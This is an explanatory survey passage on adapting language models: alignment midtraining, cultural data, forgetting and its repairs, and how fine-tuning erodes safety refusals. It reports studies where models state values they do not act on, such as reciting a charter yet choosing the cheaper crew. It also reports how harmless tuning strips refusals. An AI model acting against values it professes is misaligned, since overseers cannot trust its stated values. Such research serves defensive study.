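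### Documents and examples about animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether documents teach a value better than example answers do. They used compassion for animals, a value that developers' own post-training mostly ignores. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 generated documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A Gemini model then scored both copies' replies to 26 new questions on criteria such as whether the reply considered the animals' interests or offered a less harmful alternative.

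| Ordinary instruction examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it was gone after 5,000 ordinary examples that had nothing to do with animals. The first model lost about 25 points and the second gained about 11. The researchers suspect that their question-answer pairs had an unusual format that held the second model back until it saw more ordinary examples.

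The initial advantage isn't clear evidence for documents either. The first model learned from 5.12 million tokens on the subject and the second from only 0.19 million, because instruction tuning trains only on the answers, which were short. A fair test would need about 27 times as many answer tokens. The fading is more useful to the clinic. These models had already been instruction-tuned before they were trained on the documents, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models and found that the effect lasted. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this order may explain the difference. If so, the effect would be more likely to fade for a clinic that starts from a finished model, as the Basque results favour.

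### What a few contradictory examples can undo

Real training data is never perfectly consistent. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the examples conflict with the documents. They invented a port where an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. The clerk can either follow a charter, which divides the work by rules that don't involve price, or pick the cheapest crew. Because the port is fictional, the model can't have learned its rules in pre-training.

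Their largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model with about 110 billion parameters. They trained its base version on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of general text, and then on general instruction data. Finally, they trained it on 8,192 examples of assignments in which the charter's choice of crew was also the cheapest. In later cases where the charter and the price conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks, and then on the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, so the documents determined how each model generalized from the examples.

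The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the clerk chose the cheaper crew against the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse change cut the profit-seeking model's rate from 92% to 46%.

These results are a little less strange than the 2% suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives. Every example that fitted only one motive favoured profit. When the team used 10% of each kind and left 80% ambiguous, both motives still weakened. Either way, a small number of demonstrations had more effect than a very large amount of description.

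The change also didn't show in conversation. The model that now followed the charter 13% of the time could still recite it, and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as the model that followed it 90% of the time. The clinic therefore can't check its model's values by asking about them. It has to test the model on cases where acting on a value means giving something up, such as a patient in a hurry who wants a dose before answering any questions.

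Documents were also a weak substitute for examples when the two agreed. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions. In a second invented setting, a version of the programming language Python, models became less likely to use the undemonstrated rules as fine-tuning went on.

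Reinforcement learning weakened the effect again. When the example answers were ambiguous, charter documents raised a Gemma 4 model's rate of following the charter 34 points above a comparison model's. When the team instead rewarded correct assignments and the model answered without reasoning first, the difference was 8 points. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew.

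OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a similar result for a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on the documents about badly behaved AI, then gave both the same reasoning training. The copies still differed on Tice and colleagues' questions, though less than in the original study. On tests of realistic conversation, the two did about equally well and both did better than a copy trained on neither set, perhaps because documents of either kind made AI conduct more prominent to the model. On agent tests, all three did about the same.

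The hopeful and the sceptical studies may differ because documents seem to help a model interpret good examples and do much less without them. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples that demonstrated the conduct they wanted. Baines and colleagues used examples that left the desired conduct open or contradicted it, and OpenAI's reasoning training had nothing to do with conduct. Google DeepMind combined documents with example conversations to give Gemini 3 Flash particular traits, and also found the conversations effective at instilling them robustly. Most of these experiments are recent, and Baines and colleagues usually ran each condition once, in an artificial setting. They also expect that the largest developers have better methods than the published ones.

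Two percent of the clinic's three hundred answers is six. Nobody knows whether six careless answers would be enough to undo the effect of training on its documents, but a nurse can find and correct them in an afternoon.

### How much culture each stage contains

If instruction tuning has so much influence over a model's values, it matters which cultures appear in the data. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items from public datasets. They counted an item as cultural if it involved, for example, local knowledge, customs, preferences or stereotypes. The last column covers only medicine.

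| Stage and dataset | Cultural items, all subjects | Cultural items, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (CulturaX) | 65.0% | 30.2% |
| Instruction tuning (Dolci) | 12.1% | 6.4% |
| Preference optimisation (UltraFeedback) | 17.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning training (OpenThoughts) | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The team describes a funnel in which cultural content shrinks at each stage, but its overall share rises between the instruction and preference data. This is largely because mathematics problems, which rarely contain cultural content, make up about 42% of the labelled instruction data and 4% of the preference data. Within subjects, the decline is more consistent, and the share is lower in the preference data for seven of the eleven, including medicine.

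The drop after pre-training is probably real but smaller than it looks. The team labelled whole documents from pre-training but only the users' side of the later data, and a long web page is more likely to mention a local custom than a short question. The pre-training sample also had the same number of documents for each of 79 languages other than English, which is far from the usual mixture. The human labellers often disagreed about what counts as cultural, with agreement ranging from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

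Adding languages made the data cover more places but soon stopped raising the share of cultural content. The way people collected the data mattered more. In the Aya dataset, which volunteers from many countries wrote, 68% of the prompts were cultural. In real conversations with chatbots, the share was 24%, twice the share in the instruction data, so developers may be training models on less cultural content than users bring to them.

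These counts measure what a model had the chance to learn, and don't show that any particular share produces good answers. But they suggest that a model could read about Eritrean fasting customs in pre-training and never see an example of an answer that takes them into account. The clinic's examples could include such answers if the nurses write about patients' lives as well as their symptoms.

### Learning from a group's own writing

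The clinic might also train its model on the community's writing, such as forum posts, letters and local news, in the hope that the model will absorb the community's values along with its language. Children are a useful test case because most instruction data comes from adults. Nayeem and Rafiei (2024) point out in *KidLM* that almost three quarters of InstructGPT's annotators were between 18 and 34.

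One study continued the pre-training of RoBERTa, a small model that fills in hidden words, on 286,000 documents (about 68 million tokens) from 21 websites written for children and sometimes by them. This lowered its perplexity on texts for second-grade pupils from 32.2 to 21.4. For "My favorite food is", the original model's top answers included pizza and sushi, while the adapted model's were chicken and spaghetti. For "I am scared of", the top answer changed from death to spiders.

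So the model had learned a register and some common preferences from a modest amount of text. It had also learned to predict gentler content. In one test, researchers hid the word "bloodshed" in a sentence about something that observers had failed to stop. Adults suggested "killing" or "fighting" as simpler words. A version of the model trained more on less common words suggested "villagers", "goats" and "fun". The model couldn't see the hidden word, so it was guessing the word rather than simplifying it. Even so, a model for a children's clinic needs to be able to talk about bleeding.

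Stereotypes are another risk, since a community's writing contains its prejudices. Editors or moderators had screened the text on the children's websites, and after training on it the model completed questions of the form "why are [group] so" more positively than before. On a scale where 100 is most positive, the average rose from 19.9 to 27.7 with ordinary training and to 62.4 when training focused on less common words. Both versions were trained on the same text, so most of the improvement came from the training method. Unscreened forum posts could easily have the opposite effect.

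A deeper problem with this kind of training is that it teaches a model to write like a member of the group. A child who is scared of spiders doesn't need a model that writes as if it were scared too. Adults also wrote most of the text on the children's websites, so the model partly learned what adults think children should read. No children judged the results. Turning such a model into an assistant takes example answers, and Nayeem and Rafiei warn that training on existing examples, which adults wrote, could remove what the model had learned about children. Bhatia and colleagues' results make that worry more plausible. The clinic should have people who know its patients write the examples.

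*Modular Pluralism* (2024) avoids part of the problem by keeping the group's voice separate from the assistant. The project fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. When a user asks a question, these community models write comments, and a larger model uses them to answer. It can summarise all the comments, or pick the one that best fits a requested viewpoint. To estimate how a whole population would answer, it can work out a separate set of answer probabilities d_i from each comment and combine them:

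d = Σ w_i · d_i

where w_i is the community's share of the population. A single reward model trained on pooled preferences, by contrast, fixes one average for everybody.

The answers covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. The system also got slightly better at predicting the most common survey answer in a given group of Americans. With ChatGPT as the larger model, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.4%. Predictions for political parties improved most, as expected from models trained on political writing. A developer can add a community without retraining the large model, so the clinic could in principle pair a small Tigrinya model with a commercial one.

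But the survey test rewards the system for giving every member of a group that group's most common answer, which is close to stereotyping. A conservative news site is also a poor guide to what a particular conservative reader wants from an assistant. The comments are most useful for pointing out views the larger model might have missed, and the patient should still be able to say what she wants.

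Surveys look like a cleaner source, because they record what people say they value. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained separate LoRA versions of a model on World Values Survey answers from ten cultures, then tested each version on judging which texts people in each culture would find offensive. Their measure of distinctiveness is

D = (1/n) Σ_i M_ii / max_j M_ji

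where M_ij is the score of the version for culture i on the test for culture j. D is 1 if every culture's own version does best on its test. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct it was only 0.76, so a version trained on another country's answers often did better. Adding short descriptions of everyday situations and local norms raised it to 0.89, but adding Wikipedia articles as well brought it back to 0.76. Much of what the survey data taught seems to have been how to answer in the required format, since invalid answers fell from 21% to 11%.

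*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) used conversations instead of survey answers as training data. A large Llama model played both parts in scenes set in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom, and smaller models were then trained on the dialogues and on notes about what each speaker intended. The distance between Llama 3.1 8B's survey answers and those of real people fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Mistral 7B barely changed, and Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse.

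A language model invented the Chinese and Mexican people in these scenes. According to one note, a speaker is being humble because Chinese culture expects it towards someone older or of higher status, which may be true of many conversations but not all. Generated dialogues between a Tigrinya-speaking nurse and patient would carry the same risk of overgeneralizing, probably a greater one, because the model was trained on less text about Tigrinya speakers. The clinic could check the dialogues against a few dozen real consultations, recorded with the patients' consent.

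## What a model forgets during adaptation, and how it is restored

An adapted model can match the original's score on a general test and still have forgotten a good deal. If the clinic's model can no longer answer ten questions about drug interactions but learns to answer ten about grammar, its average score stays the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowledge shouldn't be averaged like this, because learning one fact doesn't make up for losing another.

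### Counting answers that turn wrong

Their measure compares a model's answers to each question before and after training. Raw forgetting is the share of questions that the model got right before and wrong after. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions both times would show 25% raw forgetting on average, even if it had lost no knowledge.

To correct for luck, the team assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among k options. For every lucky guess there are then k − 1 wrong ones, so the wrong answers show how many of the right ones were lucky. With a for accuracy, luck alone would produce this much forgetting:

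F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

In the team's example, accuracy on a test with four options falls from 80% to 70%. If no answer turned from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 10%. The 20% of answers that were wrong before training imply that about 6.7% of all answers were lucky guesses. Of those guesses, 30% would be wrong afterwards, or 2% of all answers. Corrected forgetting is therefore 8%, although the paper's text gives about 6%, which doesn't follow from its formula. The same fall in accuracy could involve much more forgetting. If 25% of the answers turned wrong and 15% turned right, corrected forgetting would be 23%.

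The correction is rough and probably too small. It assumes that the model is no more likely to miss a question it had first guessed correctly than any other question it had got right. If the model guessed at the same questions both times, it would miss three quarters of the questions it had first guessed correctly, and the correction would be 5 points instead of 2.

Average loss can mislead in a similar way. *Domain adapting LLMs* describes training GPT-2 further on Wikipedia articles, after which its perplexity on unseen articles got worse. Most of the increase came from line breaks, punctuation and other tokens unrelated to the subject. The post recommends checking how highly the model ranks the right technical term in a sentence that calls for it. The clinic could do this with drug names.

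### What each stage loses

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 trained models with their starting points on 12 public tests. Continual pre-training on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting across most subjects and brought few gains outside the specialty. The mathematics models forgot the most, and larger models forgot somewhat less than smaller ones. For a coding model with 7 billion parameters, average scores suggested little forgetting, but a question-by-question count showed a moderate amount.

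Training on domain text also weakened instruction-following. A coding model asked who was president of the United States might give the answer somewhere in a reply that also included computer code. Much of the apparent forgetting went away when the prompt included a few solved examples. The model evidently still had the knowledge but had become worse at giving it in a usable form, so a patient asking a medical model a question could still get an unusable answer.

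Instruction tuning also caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in culture and general knowledge, but brought substantial gains in mathematics. The team thinks these gains come mostly from better use of knowledge already in the model. Training a base model to reason step by step caused similar forgetting and even larger gains in mathematics and logic. The "culture" category contains only two tests, one on sport and one on film recommendations, so it can't show whether a model would forget Eritrean fasting customs.

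Training an already instruction-tuned model on a small set of reasoning examples caused little loss or gain. Large sets had mixed effects, and models trained on a narrow set of coding problems forgot the most. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites work by Thede and colleagues in which post-training affected not only factual knowledge but also instruction-following, performance across languages, and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

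### Replay

Replay keeps the old behaviour in the training data, so the loss rises if the model abandons it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows why this matters with a simplified model that produces either an old or a new kind of output. Under supervised training on new data alone, the best solution never produces the old kind. If a share λ of the data is old, the best solution produces it with probability λ. Real models do better, because they can usually tell from the prompt which kind of answer to give.

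*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, measures replay and several other repairs on the same model. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, which no public model had been trained on. It started from Qwen3 8B, already trained to answer requests, and tested the model on questions about the company and on following exact instructions.

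| Training | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Replacing 30% of the documents with chat data preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions but lowered its knowledge score by 7 points. None of the mixtures the company tried maintained the original score of 85%.

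Replay normally requires old data, and Chen and colleagues note in their survey that storing it takes space and can raise privacy problems. The clinic doesn't have the developer's data. Thinking Machines didn't have it either, and had Qwen3 8B answer a public collection of prompts before the training began. Answers from the larger Qwen3 32B preserved the model's chat abilities less well, so the model's own answers seem to be the best replay data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a way to generate the prompts as well. The researchers had an instruction-tuned model write 100,000 requests, using the same technique as the Basque team.

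General text that only resembles the original training data can also reduce forgetting. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), researchers combined such text with a small penalty for drifting from the original model's probabilities. This cut forgetting to less than a seventh of the amount caused by ordinary LoRA training, and the models learned the new task equally well. A penalty ten times larger almost eliminated forgetting, but the models learned slightly less.

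Replay alone restored less in the medical experiments in *ADEPT*. Zhang and colleagues found that training Qwen3-1.7B on medical text lowered its score on a general knowledge exam from 62.6% to 59.4%, and replay raised it only to 60.5%.

### LoRA

A model adapted with LoRA can still forget, even though its original weights never change. Its output depends on the original and added weights together, so a small addition can change every answer.

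LoRA has given inconsistent results. It preserved most of Llama 2's in-context learning during training on Basque, and it prevented the collapse that *IKnow* reported with plain news text. In Zhang and colleagues' medical experiment, however, LoRA lowered the general exam score to 57.3%, below the 59.4% from training all the weights, and the model did worse on the medical tests too. At Thinking Machines, the LoRA version learned less about the company and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

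The clinic should therefore choose LoRA for its lower memory use and test for forgetting as it would with any other method. Unless the developer has merged LoRA's added weights into the model, removing them restores the original exactly, so the clinic could use the adapted version for patients and the original for other work.

### Merging

Merging needs no further training. In its simplest form, a developer moves the adapted model part of the way back towards the original:

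θ_merged = θ_original + λ · (θ_adapted − θ_original)

Here θ stands for all the weights. Setting λ to 1 gives the adapted model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Developers usually try several values of λ. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) chooses among merges by their accuracy on questions from the domain, and breaks near-ties by general knowledge and instruction-following.

Spherical interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

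θ(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) · θ_A + sin(tΩ) · θ_B] / sin Ω

Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors, and t is how far along the arc to go. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of length 1, a straight line gives a vector of length 0.71, while the arc keeps the length at 1. When the two versions of the model are still close, the angle is small and both methods give nearly the same weights.

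*Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) describes merging a clinical version of Llama with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, going 70% of the way towards the latter. The merged model kept 98.3% of the instruction-tuned model's score for following instructions and still did better on clinical tasks. Making nine candidate merges took 40 minutes, not counting the tests.

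A chat vector is the difference between a developer's chat model and the base model from which it was trained. *Chat Vector* (2023) proposed adding it to a base model that has since learned a new language, in place of new instruction tuning and RLHF:

θ_new = θ_language + (θ_chat − θ_base)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 after training on Tigrinya and 0.47 in the developer's chat model, the chat vector is 0.47 − 0.50 = −0.03, and the new value is 0.56 − 0.03 = 0.53. This keeps both changes in full, whereas averaging the Tigrinya and chat models would give 0.515 and halve each change. The method assumes that the changes the developer's post-training made to the original base model will also work in the Tigrinya model, which becomes less likely as training moves the weights further. A similar merge worked well for Basque with Qwen3 14B, but less well with the 8B model.

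### Why merging works in some studies and fails in others

Many domain projects depend on model merging. *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024) used TIES, which discards the smallest weight changes and resolves conflicts between the rest. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) used SLERP for three medical models, and the German clinical study merged every copy it tested. For *Thomson*, merging proved necessary to restore lost abilities, and a well-chosen merging ratio recovered most of them.

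Harmon and colleagues concluded that merging doesn't reliably reduce forgetting. When they merged Qwen2.5 7B with its coding version, even a small share of the original made the coding model worse. A merge with OpenThinker3, a heavily trained reasoning model, repeated words and often failed to reach an answer. Only the merge with an earlier OpenThinker model produced a slight improvement.

The two sets of results come from somewhat different tests. Domain projects mostly use merging to restore instruction-following, while the coding merge joined two base models that had little of that ability to restore. Harmon and colleagues also counted every answer that went from right to wrong, whereas the domain projects mostly report averages, in which gains can cancel losses. Choosing the best of several merges also makes the published successes look more dependable than they are.

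Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models' weights had drifted too far apart. *Thomson* fits that explanation, because its developers trained on up to 200 billion tokens but kept the learning rate at or below 0.00002, which limits how far the weights move. No study has tested the explanation directly by merging the same model after different amounts of drift and counting the answers that change. Since merging takes little compute, the clinic should try it, then compare the merged model with both parent models question by question.

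### Distilling from the original model

On-policy distillation uses the original model as a teacher. The adapted model answers ordinary prompts, and the original then computes the probability it would have given to each token in those answers. The training signal for a token is

log P_original(token) − log P_adapted(token)

If the adapted model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the original would have given it 0.05, the signal is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the original would have given it 0.6, the signal is +0.18. Each token gets its own signal, so an answer of 200 tokens provides 200 corrections. These all come from situations the adapted model actually gets into, because it trains on its own current output, which is what "on-policy" means.

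Thinking Machines applied this to the version trained on 70% documents and 30% chat. Instruction-following rose from 79% to 83%, close to the original 85%. Knowledge of the company also rose, from 36% to 41%, although the prompts were unrelated to it. The model had probably become better at using what it had learned from the documents.

Training a model on answers written by its original version can make it worse at following instructions, as Thinking Machines found when it trained Qwen3 32B on its own answers with ordinary fine-tuning. The company's explanation is that each small batch of answers is slightly unrepresentative, so training on it moves the model a little away from its starting point, and the remaining answers no longer match what the model would write. In on-policy distillation, the teacher stays fixed and pulls the model back.

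The experiment tested one 8-billion-parameter model, and Thinking Machines sells access to a training service that can run the method. Large developers use similar techniques, though. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) compares the experiment with the training of GLM-5, whose developers had to preserve abilities from earlier stages of reinforcement learning during later ones.

Distilling from the original model can restore only abilities that model already had. If it wrote broken Tigrinya, distilling on Tigrinya prompts would bring back some of those errors. The clinic should probably use prompts in languages the original model handles well, then check whether the recovered abilities carry over to Tigrinya.

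### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, and in 2025 several groups found that it causes less forgetting than supervised training on example answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on six unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most sharply when it trained on mathematics.

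Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives a patient reply A 50% of the time, reply B 20% of the time and a bad reply 30% of the time, and that A and B are equally good. Reinforcement learning that rewards both can remove the bad replies and raise A and B in proportion, to 71% and 29%. If the nurses' examples all use reply B, supervised training pushes B towards 100%. Either model would then always answer well, but the KL divergence from the original is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 after reinforcement learning and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 after supervised training, with B at 100%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning settles on the good solution with the lowest divergence.

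They then tested whether this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting. In a small network trained to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, it explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about pictures of clothing. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the small network's existing outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the forgetting comes from how unfamiliar the answers are, not from supervised training itself.

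In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with larger models. Their supervised examples came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the other tests included two on safety. The table shows the points gained on the trained task and the average points lost on the other tests. A minus sign in the loss figures means a slight improvement.

| Model and trained task | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost elsewhere | Reinforcement: gained | Reinforcement: lost elsewhere |
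|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training causes forgetting partly because of a high learning rate. In the team's tests, a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the models learned less of the new task. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference to reinforcement learning in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain its advantage over supervised training. That advantage seems to come from training on the model's own fresh output.

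### Later tests of the explanation

The advantage of reinforcement learning has held up better than the claim that divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that the link didn't always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models learning new facts. Greater divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on a set of biomedical questions. Each comparison included only six models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits intact, but that the model learned the task faster with supervised training.

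Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests were too easy. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent and unfamiliar tasks in a row, including medical questions and navigation. The model clearly forgot with reinforcement learning, though less than with supervised training. With reinforcement learning, its average accuracy fell from 59.3% just after learning each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With supervised training, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%.

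Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence has to be measured on the old tasks, because a model can stay close to its former behaviour on new questions while drifting on old ones. They prove that the average reward lost on an old task is at most

B · √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum length of an answer in tokens and D the average divergence per token on that task. The guarantee is weak in practice. For answers of 200 tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, D would have to be below 0.0001 to rule out a loss of more than 10 points. A method based on the idea, which restrains the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, worked much better than the guarantee suggests, and accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%.

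Theory also leaves open whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves that reinforcement learning can leave old behaviour almost unchanged if the training target includes that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the supervised method in that proof has a target without the old behaviour, so the comparison reflects the targets as well as the methods. Harmon and colleagues found similar patterns of forgetting in finished reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning and in those trained on examples, but the models differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

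Reinforcement learning teaches new facts poorly, as Thinking Machines notes, so it can't replace training on text. But the clinic can get some of its protection against forgetting without running it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, supervised training caused little or no forgetting if the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data and trained only on the correct ones. Answers collected once from the starting model didn't give the same protection. The clinic's model could draft several replies to each question, the nurses could keep the good ones for training, and the improved model could then draft the next set. This takes more of the nurses' time than writing three hundred answers once, and it works only for questions that the model can already answer well some of the time.

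## How adaptation weakens safety training

A model learns to refuse harmful requests late in training, from comparatively few examples, and later training can undo this. Most work on the problem starts from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which reported that tuning a model on ordinary, harmless datasets made it more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than tuning it on harmful datasets. A clinic could therefore train its model only on good nursing advice and still end up with one that helps someone commit a crime.

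### Why harmless examples can erode refusals

Adaptation weakens safety training partly because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the team made the base model's replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A base model's training text contains enough refusals for it to continue one, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making those opening words more likely.

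The team then compared the chat model with the base model at each position k of a harmful answer:

D_k = KL( π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here x is the request and y_<k is the part of the answer before position k. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller for later ones. People who write example answers don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then stop. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written otherwise. Later training that changes how answers open can therefore remove much of the protection.

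These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, but Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCOMM*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B after tuning it on questions about telecommunications. It isn't inevitable, though. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer almost three times as strongly as ordinary DPO did.

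Training on harmless data for an unrelated task can also change a model's weights in ways that overlap with the changes caused by harmful training. Djuhera and colleagues cite earlier work in which lists, tables and mathematics moved a model's weights in directions similar to those of known harmful examples.

A third idea, elasticity, is that further training can make a model drift back towards its pre-training behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) treats a model as a compressed version of its training data. When further training changes the weights, the fit to a small dataset suffers much more than the fit to a large one, and the safety data is tiny compared with the pre-training text. The effect grew with model size and with the amount of pre-training. The theory requires only that the smaller dataset lose more, not that a spring-like force pull the model back. It also rests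 on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the study did not test the effect across a model's whole training.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked for this drift in newer models. For each of 15,000 harmless instruction examples, they measured the gradient, which shows how strongly the example would change the weights. They then trained copies of each model on 3,000 examples with large gradients, 3,000 with medium gradients, or 3,000 chosen at random. The table shows violation rates on harmful requests.

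| Model | Before tuning | Large gradients | Random | Middling gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

The copies trained on large-gradient examples also ended up closer to the pre-trained model's output probabilities, as elasticity predicts. But most of those examples had shorter answers than the original model would have written. Training on them changes how answers begin, so the first-tokens explanation fits the result about as well. This matters to the clinic under either explanation, because a nurse's reply of "How old is she?", where the model would have begun an essay, is probably the kind of example that has this effect.

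### Refusals after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning has the most direct measurements. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on a large set of telecom questions, then repeated the training with 2,500 refusals mixed in, about half a percent of the data. They also tested two published models whose developers had continued pre-training on telecom text.

| Model | Developer's version | After telecom training | With safety examples |
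|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, telecom questions | 5.0% | 36.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, telecom questions | 11.3% | 27.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, telecom questions | 18.2% | 34.5% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, telecom text | 12.2% | 78.2% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2B, telecom text | 6.8% | 77.7% | 13.5% |

A small dataset gave much the same result. Tuning Llama 3.1 on 80 telecom questions raised its violation rate from 11.3% to 17.5%, and adding ten refusals to the dataset brought the rate down to 9.8%. The clinic's set of three hundred answers is close to that scale, and ten refusals would take the nurses very little time.

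*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training on harmless reasoning tasks also weakened refusals, and that as few as 50 safety examples with written-out reasoning restored much of the protection without reducing reasoning ability.

Results for medical models vary more. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test using medical conversations in Japanese, versions of Qwen3 tuned for medicine had lower safety scores than the originals. The score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the UltraMedical models were safer than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically tuned Qwen3 8B did worse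 than the original on all six measures of clinical safety, such as handling contradictory information. Those measures concern medical judgement, so a model could fail them and still refuse every harmful request.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) provides the best evidence that the danger can be small. It tuned models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medicine, law or finance, with three runs of each setting. Violation rates in the two models with prior safety training rose by 3.3 points on average, and by 10.3 points in the worst case, Gemma 2 2B on medicine. An earlier version of the scoring program wrongly showed a collapse in Llama 3.2 1B because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, while the model used a curly one.

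In the same study, mixing in safety data raised violation rates by 9.6 points on average, probably because of the data chosen. Djuhera and colleagues used explicit refusals, while Paramkusham used the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, each of which is only the better of two and may not be a refusal. The clinic should read its safety examples before training on them.

### Refusals after continual pre-training

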